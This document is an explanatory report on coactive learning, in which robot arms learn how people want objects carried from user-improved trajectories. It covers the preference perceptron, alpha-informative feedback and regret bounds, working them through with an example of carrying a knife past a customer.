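# Coactive learning from user-improved trajectories in robot manipulation

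## Why a robot arm has to learn how people want things carried

Coactive learning is a machine learning method in which a system proposes an answer, a person replies with a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the difference. The person's answer need not be the best possible, and it comes without a rating. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University introduced the method in 2012 with search engines and film recommendations in mind. A year later, another group at Cornell began using it to teach robot arms how people want objects carried.

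*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) includes a grocery checkout task in which a robot has to move a kitchen knife across the counter while a person stands beside it. Many paths avoid hitting anything, but some of them take the blade past the customer's chest, and people would accept very few. The knife has to stay a safe distance from anyone nearby. It is difficult to get a robot to respect that requirement, along with the hundreds of similar wishes people have about glasses of water and cartons of eggs.

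### The arm and its planner

A manipulator is a robot arm made of rigid links connected by several joints, with motors that move the links and a gripper or other tool, called the end effector, at the end. The arm's configuration is a description of where all its parts are. The textbook *Modern Robotics*, in its chapter on *configuration space*, defines the degrees of freedom as the smallest number of real-valued coordinates that can represent a configuration. A door has one, the angle at its hinge, while a coin lying heads up on a table has three, two for its position and one for its orientation.

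The Cornell group worked with two robots, Baxter and PR2, whose arms each have seven degrees of freedom. According to a technical manual from the manufacturer Brooks Automation, six are generally enough to put a gripper at any position and angle within reach, often with eight possible arm postures for the same gripper position. With a seventh, the number of postures is infinite. Human arms have the same extra freedom, which is why the elbow can still swing when the hand is flat on a table.

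A trajectory is the full motion of the arm from start to goal. The robot stores it as a sequence of waypoints, each an arm configuration described by seven numbers. A trajectory with fifty waypoints has 350 numbers, so many different trajectories are possible even for one knife and one counter.

The program that computes a trajectory is called the planner. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* defines basic motion planning as finding a path from a start configuration to a goal configuration through free space, the set of configurations in which the robot hits nothing. A path that clears the customer's arm by two centimetres solves this problem as well as one that clears it by half a metre. Many planners also accept a cost function, which gives each path a number that the planner tries to keep low. A cost function can favour paths with more clearance, but somebody has to supply that function.

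The Cornell researchers use a score function, which represents the number a user would implicitly give a trajectory in a particular context, with higher numbers being better. The context is all the information the robot has before it plans, which includes the task, the object in its gripper, and the objects and people around it. Users never write these scores down, and most could not if asked.

### Where hand-written rules run out

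An engineer can write the score function by hand for some preferences. For example, keeping a glass of water upright means limiting one angle. Other researchers had already built planners that constrained the robot's distance from a person and its visibility to that person.

Preferences about pairs of objects are harder. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) gives the case of a heavy item and a fragile one. A straight path may take the heavy item over the fragile one, and people want the arm to go around. This preference is easy to state in English, but a planner also requires specific rules for which objects count as heavy, how far to the side the arm should go, and whether to make the detour when it brings a metal box close to somebody's head.

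The researchers describe objects by their properties and give six examples: heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. If the engineer pairs each property of the carried object with each property of a nearby object, there are 36 combinations to consider before setting any distances. Many will turn out not to matter, but someone has to go through them to find out which.

Preferences also conflict. In one scene from the 2013 paper, the robot has to move a flower vase across a cluttered counter, and it must either contort its arm or tilt the vase. Contorting the arm is tolerable for the moment but causes trouble if the robot has to pack the vase afterwards. An engineer who has written the rules "keep the vase upright" and "avoid contorted postures" can't tell from them which one to break. The choice depends on how much people mind each fault, and yes-or-no rules are bad at capturing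 differences of degree.

Jain and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly code such preferences in advance, because the engineer does not know where and how the robot will work. This is probably too strong as a general claim. They wrote a rule-based planner for comparison, found it hard to specify the preference about carrying heavy objects over fragile ones, and reported that the planner did clearly worse than the learning robot. But they wrote the planner themselves, and a patient engineer with one fixed counter and a known stock of groceries might write a much better one. The argument is more convincing for a home, where nobody can predict which objects the robot will handle.

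### Showing the robot a whole motion

People who cannot write down what they want may be able to show it. In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task and the robot learns to imitate them. Before 2013, researchers had used this method for helicopter aerobatics and for the game of catching a ball in a cup. A common form for robot arms is kinesthetic teaching, in which the motors cancel the weight of the arm and the person guides the arm by hand through the motion while the robot records.

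Jain and colleagues call demonstrating a motion extremely challenging on arms with many joints. The demonstrator has to set both the gripper's position and the whole arm's posture at every moment, and the postures have to follow one another consistently in space and time. Someone guiding a knife past a customer will be watching the knife and paying little attention to where the arm's elbow goes.

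There is evidence that this is difficult, though less so than the wording suggests. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012), 34 students without robotics experience guided the seven-joint arm of a humanoid robot through small tasks, such as putting a block through a hole or closing the lid of a box. When the students recorded one continuous motion, 16 taught the skill with full success, 9 with partial success, and 9 failed.

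The same study also tested something close to the coactive idea. Of the 34 students, 22 also received a slightly wrong ready-made skill, for example one that landed a fingertip a few centimetres off its target, and edited it posture by posture. Fourteen succeeded fully and two failed. The full success rate was 64 percent, compared with 46, but this condition always came last, so practice accounts for some unknown part of the gain. Editing posture by posture does not seem to explain the gain by itself, since only 9 of the 34 students succeeded when they built a skill that way from scratch. Twelve of the 22 said the rough starting point had made teaching easier, 5 said it had made it harder and 5 said it made no difference.

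Hand-guiding has done better in newer studies. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, had twelve university students compare it with two kinds of remote control on a seven-joint arm. The students needed less practice to feel confident with hand-guiding and rated it the most intuitive. Robots that learned from one trained demonstrator's hand-guided motions also did best on two of three tasks. Still, the students preferred remote control for collecting data in bulk, because hand-guiding is tiring and the robot has to replay every recording. Researchers have gathered most existing datasets by remote control.

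Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, ran a similar comparison with eight people, all of whom said hand-guiding was the easiest method. Replays of the hand-guided recordings succeeded 83 percent of the time at touching a point with a probe and 58 percent of the time at wrapping a cable around a fixture. They also report the posture problem that the Cornell group had described, in which a user can guide the arm into a configuration that works for the moment but is bad for the next part of the task.

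Ordinary people can guide a seven-joint arm, and moving a knife through open air is surely closer to the easy tasks in these studies than to cable wrapping. However, the studies of novices measured only whether the arm completed the task. Learning from demonstration, in the form the Cornell group was arguing against, also assumes that the demonstrated motion is the best one or close to it. A demonstrator can move the knife safely to the other side and still pass it closer to the customer than they would have liked. Later versions allow for noisy demonstrations, but they still assume that the motion is near the best, or at least better than small variations of itself. A person who had never thought about how a knife should travel before seeing a robot carry one may have no such motion to demonstrate.

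### What a person can give back

Jain and colleagues compare the problem to web search, where users find it very hard to name the best pages for a query but much easier to click on a result that looks better than the ones above it. This raises the broader question of what kind of feedback to ask people for.

*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) compares four settings for online learning, in which a system learns round by round while in use. The vocabulary comes from gambling, where an "arm" is the lever of a slot machine. The table below is adapted from the paper's, with "arm" changed to "option" to avoid confusion with robot arms, and with the knife example added.

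| Setting | What the system does | What it observes | With the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Picks one option | A number for that option | The customer gives the motion 3 out of 10 |
| Experts | Picks one option | A number for every option | The customer scores every possible motion |
| Dueling bandits | Picks two options | Which of the two is better | The robot shows two motions and the customer points to one |
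| Coactive learning | Picks one option | Another option, which is better | The robot shows one motion and the customer returns a better one |

The experts setting, which involves no human expert despite its name, fits cases such as the stock market, where anyone can look up how every share did at the end of the day. No customer can rate every motion of a seven-joint arm in this way. The table omits demonstration because it belongs to supervised learning, where the system receives the best answer.

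People can at least give a motion a single rating, but Shivaswamy and Joachims object that they have difficulty doing so consistently. A customer who gives the first motion a 6 has nothing to compare it with, and might call it a 3 after seeing five more. This seems right, but the Cornell roboticists had experts rate 3,400 motions from one to five to measure how well their robots had learned. They did not give those ratings to the coactive learner. Evidently ratings are usable when someone does the work of rating, and that work is at least as much of an obstacle as the inconsistency.

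The dueling setting is the most similar to coactive learning. It also avoids numeric scores, but the robot picks both of the options being compared, whereas in coactive learning the user picks the second. Suppose that early in training, every motion the robot proposes passes too close to the customer. In the dueling setting, the customer can only say which of two bad motions is less bad. In coactive learning, the customer can offer a motion that the planner never produced. How much this helps depends on where the customer gets that motion. The Cornell robots let users choose from the robot's own ranked list, but every motion on the list can be bad even when the ranking is right. The user then has to take hold of the arm and correct a waypoint by hand.

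In Shivaswamy and Joachims's model, the user and the system work toward the same result. The user can recognise a better option but cannot search through all of them, so the system does the searching, without being given the user's preferences. In each round the system proposes an option, and the user looks at a limited set of alternatives and returns a better one, but the system never observes how much better it is. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average shortfall from the best option still shrinks over the rounds, provided the improvements are large enough relative to what was possible.

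### From search engines to robot arms

Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the method in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* at the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning and tried it on web search and film recommendation. In their search example, the engine shows pages A, B, C and D in that order, and the user clicks on B and D. The system can infer that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. This is unlikely to be the best possible ranking, but it improves on the first. When they checked the idea on records of 16 students using Google, rankings rebuilt from the clicks were better than the original on about 60 percent of queries and worse on about 10 percent.

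These clicks take no extra effort, since people click on results anyway. With a robot, the user has to stop and make each improvement on purpose, so the robot has to learn from far fewer of them. The 2012 paper nevertheless ends its list of likely applications with "personal robotics". That application came a year later, in the paper Joachims wrote with Jain and colleagues for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which Baxter worked through 16 checkout tasks.

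In the same year, *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*, by Jain, Sharma and Saxena, presented the method to a robotics audience at the International Symposium on Robotics Research and added the PR2 robot with 35 household tasks. One figure shows the checkout problem and how a user corrects it. Baxter carries a knife too close to a person, and the user stops the robot, takes hold of its wrist, moves the knife away and turns it. The full robotics account, which combines the two earlier papers and adds the proofs, appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2015, and Jain and colleagues posted their own version in January 2016. The longer journal treatment of the theory also appeared in 2015. By then, other groups had applied coactive learning to finding patterns in data and to robotic monitoring.

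These robot results are more than ten years old. Researchers have since had arms learn from a push mid-motion, and have collected improvements from crowds, from people wearing exoskeletons and from written language. This report covers the original method first, then that later work.

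## How one round works

In the robot version of coactive learning by Jain and colleagues, a round begins when the robot receives a context. The planner samples a set of trajectories, and the robot ranks them by its estimate of how the user would score them. The user either lets the arm carry out the top-ranked trajectory or returns an improved one, and the robot updates its estimate. Early proposals can be far from what anyone wants, so users watched the motions in a simulator before deciding what feedback to give.

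The same procedure can be used outside robotics. In 2012 Shivaswamy and Joachims also gave the example of a user correcting a machine translation. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) starts to develop a theory of learning from people's edits to text written by large language models.

### The score and the update

To estimate the score, the robot describes each trajectory by its features, which are measured properties such as the distance between the knife and the nearest person. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

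s(x, y; w) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the context, y is a trajectory, φ(x, y) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The method assumes that the user's true score has the same form, with true weights w\*. In their 2015 account, Shivaswamy and Joachims treat these weights as unknown to both the system and the user. For example, the customer at the checkout does not have to know that clearance matters to them twice as much as speed.

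The learning rule is the preference perceptron. All weights start at zero, and after each round the system computes

new w = old w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

where y is the proposed trajectory and ȳ is the one the user returned. If the returned trajectory has more of some feature, the weight on that feature goes up, and if it has less, the weight goes down. When the user accepts the proposal, ȳ and y are the same trajectory, the difference is zero and the weights stay where they are.

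Shivaswamy and Joachims published this rule, the preference perceptron, in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), the year before they named the setting coactive learning. It resembles the standard perceptron, an older rule for sorting examples into classes, but it can use any answer that improves on the system's own, while the standard perceptron needs the correct answer after each mistake.

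The perceptron also needs little computing time, because it does not have to store old feedback or retrain on it. In a web-search experiment from the 2011 paper, it took about 30 minutes. A ranking support vector machine, retrained each time its set of examples grew by 10%, took about 20 hours on the same computer.

### Three ways past the customer

Suppose the arm has to carry a knife past a customer and only two features matter, clearance from the customer and shortness of the path. (The real robots used many more.) The planner has found three motions. Motion A passes close to the customer, B passes farther away, and C swings widest. The customer's true weights are 1 for clearance and 0.5 for shortness.

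| Motion | Clearance | Shortness | True score | Robot's score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

With zero weights every motion scores zero, so the robot's first choice is arbitrary. Suppose it shows A. The customer has not thought of swinging as wide as C, and returns B. B has 0.3 more clearance and 0.2 less shortness than A, so the weights become (0.3, −0.2). C now scores highest, so the robot proposes it in the next round even though nobody has shown it C.

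This happens because the update shifts the weights toward more clearance, even if the path is longer, and C goes further in that direction than B. If the customer had returned C straight away, the weights would have become (0.7, −0.5) and the robot would still have proposed C, so in this example the partial improvement, B, was as useful as the best motion, C.

The weights are still wrong, though, because the customer likes short paths and the robot now has a negative weight on shortness. This does no harm among A, B and C, where the motions with more clearance are also longer. But suppose in later rounds the planner finds a motion D at (0.8, 0.3), with the same clearance as C and a slightly longer path. Its true score is 0.95, a little below C's, but the robot ranks it first.

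| Round | Weights before | Robot proposes | Customer returns | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | B | (0.3, −0.2) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.2) | C | accepts | (0.3, −0.2) |
| 3, D now available | (0.3, −0.2) | D | C | (0.3, −0.1) |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.1) | D | C | (0.3, 0) |
| 5 | (0.3, 0) | D, tied with C | C | (0.3, 0.1) |
| 6 | (0.3, 0.1) | C | accepts | (0.3, 0.1) |

The customer has to make the same correction up to three times, depending on how the robot breaks the tie in round 5, and returns the best motion each time. C and D are nearly alike, so their features differ only slightly and each update is small. Making every update ten times larger would not help, because the weights start at zero, so they would all be ten times larger too and the ranking would stay the same. However, the motion the robot proposes in each of these mistakes is only 0.05 worse for the customer than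 the best one.

### How much better the answer has to be

A user who returns a barely better motion every time will not teach the robot much. To say how much better the answers are, Shivaswamy and Joachims compare the improvement with the largest improvement possible. Write s\*(y) for the user's true score of a trajectory, leaving out the context, and y\* for the best trajectory. Feedback is strictly alpha-informative if, in every round,

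s\*(ȳ) − s\*(y) ≥ α (s\*(y\*) − s\*(y))

for some fixed α above 0 and no greater than 1. In the first round of the example, the customer gained 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2 out of a possible 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45, so α is 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. A user with an α of 1 returns the best motion every time. The customer closed the whole gap in rounds 3 to 5, but the condition has to hold in all rounds, so the first one keeps α at 0.44.

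People will sometimes miss any such standard. The slackened version, which Shivaswamy and Joachims simply call alpha-informative feedback, therefore subtracts an amount ξ, the slack, from the right-hand side:

s\*(ȳ) − s\*(y) ≥ α (s\*(y\*) − s\*(y)) − ξ

Suppose α is 0.5. The first round then requires a gain of 0.225, but the customer's change gains only 0.2, so the slack is 0.025. If the robot instead proposes B and the customer returns A by mistake, the score drops by 0.2 in a round that required a gain of 0.125, and the slack rises to 0.325.

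With enough slack, as Shivaswamy and Joachims point out, the inequality fits any feedback, even from someone who always picks the worse motion. Calling a user's feedback alpha-informative in this sense therefore means little without stating how large the slack is. The bound they prove on average regret, the mean shortfall from the best trajectory, gets looser as the slack grows.

In the 2012 version, the slack could not be negative. The 2015 version replaces the inequality with an equality and allows negative slack, so a round where the user does better than required can offset one where they do worse. At an α of 0.25, the first round requires a gain of only 0.1125, so the customer's gain of 0.2 gives a slack of −0.0875.

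Expected alpha-informative feedback is an even weaker condition, because it only has to hold on average over the answers a user might give to the same proposal. Suppose the robot proposes B, and the customer returns C four times out of five and mistakenly returns A the other time. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gap between B and C is 0.25, so α is 0.64 even though one answer in five is worse than the proposal. Jain and colleagues use this version for their robots, again with slack for users whose answers fall short on average.

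Neither α nor the slack appears in the update. They are used only to analyse the method, and the robot could not calculate them anyway, because that would require the true scores and the best trajectory. Nobody therefore has to estimate how good a particular customer is at improving motions before switching the robot on. The same feedback can be described by many pairs of α and slack, and the mathematical guarantee holds for all of them.

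### A user who looks at some of the options

The customer who returned B made no error. In the model that Shivaswamy and Joachims use, the user considers a subset of all the options and returns the best one in it:

ȳ = the y in the user's subset with the highest s\*(y)

The user decides what goes into the subset. Someone searching the web might add to it by reading further down the page or rewording the query. The customer with the knife considered A and B, and B was better. Shivaswamy and Joachims call such a user boundedly rational, and they also allow the user's choice from the subset to be only approximately the best.

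This makes acceptance hard to interpret. If the subset contains nothing better, the user accepts the proposal, and the robot records the same thing as it would from a fully satisfied user. For example, if the robot proposes B and the customer can't think of anything better, the weights don't change, C goes unused, and the round adds a slack of 0.11 at an α of 0.44.

The model also depends on the features. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), which applies the method to choosing configurations of items, criticizes coactive learning for assuming that the user and the learner always have access to the complete set of features. The objection seems too strong for the user, who can prefer B to A without having heard of a clearance feature, but it is fair for the robot. If the customer returned B because the blade pointed away from them, and no feature measures the angle of the blade, the update will attribute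 the preference to clearance.

### What the robot can infer from one improvement

When the customer prefers B to A, the robot learns one inequality about the true weights. Writing w₁ for the weight on clearance and w₂ for the weight on shortness,

0.3 w₁ − 0.2 w₂ > 0

With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a graph, and the inequality means that the true weights lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The improvement does not show how far the true weights are from the boundary.

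For a customer who likes both clearance and short paths, the inequality means that w₁ is more than two-thirds of w₂. B is the best of the three motions if w₁ is between two-thirds and three-quarters of w₂, and C is the best if w₁ is more than three-quarters of w₂. The robot's choice of C was therefore a good guess, but given the customer's answer, B could still have been the best.

An ordinary comparison between two motions gives an inequality of the same form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, and treat an improvement as a choice between the robot's trajectory and the user's. A demonstration is much more informative if the demonstrator has shown the best motion, because that motion must then score at least as high as every other, which gives 999 inequalities for a set of 1,000 sampled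 motions.

The advantage of coactive learning over comparisons must come from which pairs are compared. In coactive learning the user does the exploring, which a dueling algorithm has to do itself with little to guide it early on.

Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the preference perceptron with a dueling algorithm in a simulation on web-search data. In each round, the dueling algorithm made a random change to its weights, merged the old and new rankings into one list for a simulated user, and took a small step toward the new weights if the user's choices favoured the new ranking. The preference perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match the dueling algorithm's performance after around 28,000, even though the dueling algorithm used the best of 25 combinations of settings, chosen in hindsight.

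That ratio probably overstates the benefit for a robot. The dueling algorithm reduced each answer to a single preference between two rankings, while the perceptron learned from the whole reordered list. Random changes are also a crude way to choose comparisons, and Jeon and colleagues cite methods that choose them actively. A user correcting a knife motion would have to do the extra exploring by hand.

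### Checking the assumption with clicks

The method relies on people returning something better than what they were offered. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this using click records from 16 students in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007). Of the 22 students recruited for that part of the study, these 16 had usable eye-tracking data. They all searched for answers to the same 10 questions, starting from Google. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York.

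Shivaswamy and Joachims reconstructed a ranking for each question by taking the results of the student's first query and moving everything the student had clicked to the top, including results found after rewording the query. Students averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. Five judges had separately ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers used those rankings to score both the original and reconstructed lists, giving more weight to results near the top.

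The rebuilt ranking was better than the original on about 60 percent of queries and worse on 10 percent. On the rest, the two scored the same, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the ranking unchanged. Unchanged rankings are harmless because the preference perceptron does not change its weights when the two rankings are identical.

The study also tested bad proposals, which matter for a robot that starts from zero weights. About a third of the students received Google's ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the top two swapped. None of them suspected the change, and their clicks still gave accurate preferences. Shivaswamy and Joachims explain that a poor list makes good results harder to find but is easier to improve on. The evidence is modest because each group had only about five students.

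Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Under Google's normal order, the judges thought the second result more relevant than the first in 20 cases. Students clicked only the first result in five of these and only the second in two. Students who saw the reversed list also clicked on less relevant results on average. A click is therefore poor evidence that a page is good, but stronger evidence that it is better than the pages the student passed over to reach it. In an earlier phase with other students, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8 percent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time.

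These figures support the assumption that people's choices usually contain an improvement, but they do not show what value of α to expect. Shivaswamy and Joachims think the best trade-off between α and slack will depend on factors such as the user's motivation and the difficulty of the query. The judges also stood in for the searchers, which is reasonable for a factual question such as where a mountain is. Judges could not check in the same way how close a knife may come to a customer, because that is up to the customer.

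## What the regret bound promises

After one correction, the robot in the knife example proposed the best motion, C, but a few rounds later it was making small mistakes with D. To judge a whole run like this, Shivaswamy and Joachims use the average regret. In each round they take the gap between the user's true score for the best trajectory and the true score for the proposed one, then average these gaps over all T rounds:

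average regret = (1/T) × the sum over rounds of [s\*(y\*) − s\*(y)]

In the six rounds of the example, the gaps were 0.45, 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the average regret was 0.6/6, or 0.1. A proposal's gap counts toward the regret even if the customer then replaces the proposal with something better. Regret also depends on the size of each mistake, whereas the usual analysis of the standard perceptron counts the number of mistakes. The robot made four mistakes, but three-quarters of its regret came from the first one.

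Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on this average, even though the robot never sees the true scores. For the preference perceptron, and for any α above 0 and up to 1,

average regret ≤ (sum of the slacks)/(αT) + 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T)

Here ‖w\*‖ is the Euclidean norm of the true weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is an upper bound on the norm of the feature vector for any trajectory and context. If the user always closes at least a fraction α of the gap, there is no slack and the bound shrinks toward zero as 1/√T. If the user keeps falling short of that fraction, the bound levels off at the average slack divided by α.

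The theorem is valuable because it makes no assumption about how contexts arise, so every round can bring a new one. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) point out that doing better is trivial with a finite set of contexts and no slack. For instance, the robot could remember the last trajectory the customer returned in each context and propose it again. The gap in that context would shrink by at least a fraction α every time, so the robot's total regret in that context could not exceed the first gap divided by α. But a robot that only did this would learn nothing about new counters.

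### The proof

In each round, the robot adds the difference d = φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to its weights. The proof tracks how long the vector of learned weights can become and how closely it aligns with the true weights.

If the weights before a round are w, their squared length afterwards is

‖w + d‖² = ‖w‖² + 2 w · d + ‖d‖²

The middle product, w · d, is the returned trajectory's score minus the proposed trajectory's score, both under the robot's current weights. The robot proposed the trajectory with the highest current score, so this product can't be positive. (The argument needs the returned trajectory to be among those the robot ranked, which may fail when a person moves the arm by hand.) The last part, ‖d‖², is at most 4R², because two lists of length R or less can differ by at most 2R. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round. Since the weights start at zero, after T rounds

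‖w‖ ≤ 2R√T

Each update is either at right angles to the current weights or points partly against them, so the length of the weight vector can't grow in proportion to T, as it could if every update pointed the same way.

Next, multiply the learned weights by the true ones. The learned weights are the sum of all the differences d, and w\* · d is the true score of the returned trajectory minus that of the proposed one. So after T rounds

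w\* · w = the sum over rounds of [s\*(ȳ) − s\*(y)]

which is the total improvement the user has made. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths, and this gives

total improvement ≤ 2R‖w\*‖√T

Nothing so far depends on α, but the inequality already shows that no user can improve every proposal by a fixed amount forever. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, a user who gained 0.1 in every round would reach the limit after 400 rounds. The robot must eventually stop making large mistakes that this user can fix.

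It could still be making mistakes the user doesn't fix, and this is where α comes in. By the definition of alpha-informative feedback, the improvement in each round is at least α times the gap, minus the slack. Adding up the rounds gives

α × (total gap) − (total slack) ≤ 2R‖w\*‖√T

and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

In the six knife rounds, nearly all the looseness in the bound comes from the length of the learned weights, which is 0.32 when the proof allows for 4.9. The proof has to allow for an update of length 2 in every round, but the actual updates had lengths of 0.36 and 0.1, and two of them shortened the weight vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz step adds almost no looseness. The final weights were (0.3, 0.1) and the true weights are (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.35, which equals the sum of the customer's improvements (0.2 once and 0.05 three times), and the product of their lengths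 is 0.354.

Jain and colleagues repeat this proof for their robots in an appendix. Equation (14) there has the wrong sign on the slack, though their final bound has the right one. The equation limits the gap to (improvement − slack)/α, when it should be (improvement + slack)/α. The earlier case, where the robot proposes B and the customer returns A by mistake, shows the difference. The improvement was −0.2, α was 0.5 and the slack was 0.325, so adding the slack gives (−0.2 + 0.325)/0.5 = 0.25, exactly the gap between B and C. Subtracting it gives −1.05, and a gap can't be negative.

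### The bound in numbers

Suppose R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1 and the user's feedback has no slack. True scores then lie between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2. The table gives the number of rounds after which the theorem guarantees a given average regret.

| α | Average regret of 0.5 | Average regret of 0.1 | Average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
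| 0.1 | 1,600 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

With an α of 0.1, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after 40,000 rounds. At one minute per round, that is nearly 28 days without a break. Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many rounds, as does keeping the same guarantee when α is half as large.

When α is small, slack loosens the bound further. If α is 0.1 and the user falls short by an average of 0.01 per round, the bound never gets below 0.1.

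In the knife example with three motions, R can be 1, ‖w\*‖ is about 1.12 and α is 0.44, so the bound is roughly 5.03/√T. The worst motion, A, is only 0.45 below the best, so a robot that always showed A would have an average regret of 0.45. The bound doesn't drop below 0.45 until about round 125, while the real robot needed one improvement.

A better choice of α helps somewhat here. The same feedback also fits an α of 1, with the customer's imperfect first answer as a single slack of 0.25, and the bound then becomes informative after 26 rounds. This works because the customer fell short only once. If a customer closed a tenth of the gap every time, an α of 1 would add slack in every round with a mistake.

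The bound is a worst case, but learning was much faster in Shivaswamy and Joachims's simulations of web search and film recommendation, where regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. It seems fair to read the theorem as a guarantee that learning will not stall as long as the feedback is good, and to use experiments to estimate how long it takes.

A low average regret doesn't mean that every proposal is good. An average of 0.1 over 40,000 rounds is a total of 4,000, which could come from 2,000 rounds with the largest possible gap of 2. For a customer standing next to a knife, those rounds matter more than the average, and the theorem doesn't specify when they might occur.

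Second, the robot can have low regret without having found the user's weights. The theorem does not establish that the learned score function converges to the user's hidden function, although Jain and colleagues write that it theoretically does. If A, B and C had remained the only motions in the knife example, the robot would have proposed C forever with no further regret, even though its weight on shortness was still wrong.

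### Other updates and other losses

A shop might want to update its robots once a day instead of after every correction. In the batch version, the robot keeps the same weights for k rounds and then adds all k differences at once. The term in the bound that doesn't involve slack grows by a factor of √k, so a robot that updates every 10 rounds needs ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Shivaswamy and Joachims tried batches of up to 50 and found a much smaller penalty than √k.

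The theorem also holds for expected alpha-informative feedback, which Jain and colleagues use. The bound has the same form, but it limits the expected regret over all the ways the user might have answered, and its slack measures how far the user falls short on average. A robot that gets an unlucky series of answers could still exceed the bound. To test the weaker condition, Shivaswamy and Joachims mixed random answers with good ones while keeping α at 0.5 on average. After many rounds, the regret was close to the regret with a simulated user who met the α = 0.5 condition every time.

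The exponentiated version changes the update itself. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how much more of that feature the returned trajectory has, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. The true weights must also be non-negative and sum to one. To handle something the user dislikes, the designer can enter the feature a second time with its sign reversed. Without slack, the bound is

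average regret ≤ S (2 ln N + ½)/(α√T)

where N is the number of features and S is the largest value any one of them can take.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many features the user cares about. With 200 features, each between 0 and 1, R can be as large as 14.1. For a user who cares about only one feature, the perceptron's bound is then 28.3/(α√T) and the exponentiated version's is about 11.1/(α√T). For a user who cares equally about all 200, the perceptron's bound falls to 2/(α√T) while the other stays the same. In the experiments, the exponentiated version tended to do slightly better in early rounds, and in most cases the two were about equal later. The exponentiated version's proven bound also requires setting the number of rounds in advance, which is awkward for a home robot.

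Average regret treats a gap of 0.4 as twice as bad as a gap of 0.2, but a user might think it four times as bad when the robot is handling a knife. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore allow the loss to be any convex function of the gap, as long as it never falls when the gap widens and its slope stays below a fixed limit. Convexity means that each equal increase in the gap adds at least as much loss as the one before. The algorithm makes smaller updates as the rounds go on, and it moves the weights back into a bounded region whenever an update takes them outside it. The average loss still approaches the lowest possible loss at the rate of 1/√T, but the bound has larger constants than before, and its slack term no longer lets the user's good rounds offset the bad ones.

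A faster rate is possible if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. A second-order algorithm then brings the average to within about log(T)/T of the minimum when there is no slack. The algorithm keeps a table of the directions it has already updated in and takes shorter steps in those directions. The bound is proportional to the number of features, and each round can take time proportional to the cube of that number.

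This proof doesn't cover ordinary regret, because the corresponding loss is linear and has no curvature. In the noise-free simulations, however, ordinary regret also fell at about the faster rate. With noisy answers, the second-order algorithm performed about as well as the simpler one on web search and kept some advantage on films.

### Faster rates with a fixed set of features

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a lower bound, which shows that no coactive learning algorithm can beat 1/√T in every case. In their construction, each round has two options, +1 and −1, and depends on a single feature that no earlier round used. Whichever option the algorithm picks, the user prefers the other and returns it. Because the user always returns the best option available, α is 1.

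The true weight on each feature has size 1/√T, so the weight vector has length 1. The algorithm picks an option worth −1/√T when one worth 1/√T is available, so it loses 2/√T in every round and its average regret is 2/√T. The paper states the result only up to a constant, but when R, ‖w\*‖ and α all equal 1, the upper bound is also 2/√T, so even the constant can't be improved in general.

This user is unusual, though, because over 10,000 rounds they would have 10,000 separate wishes, each relevant only once, and nothing the robot learned about one would help with another. A real robot uses the same list of features in every round. Shivaswamy and Joachims noted the difference in 2015 and left open whether better algorithms exist when the number of features is fixed.

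Total regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, at least for users who give very good answers. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) consider a map service that recommends a route and then sees which one the driver takes, which they assume is always the best route. With d features, one of their algorithms keeps total regret to the order of d log T, so the average falls as d log(T)/T.

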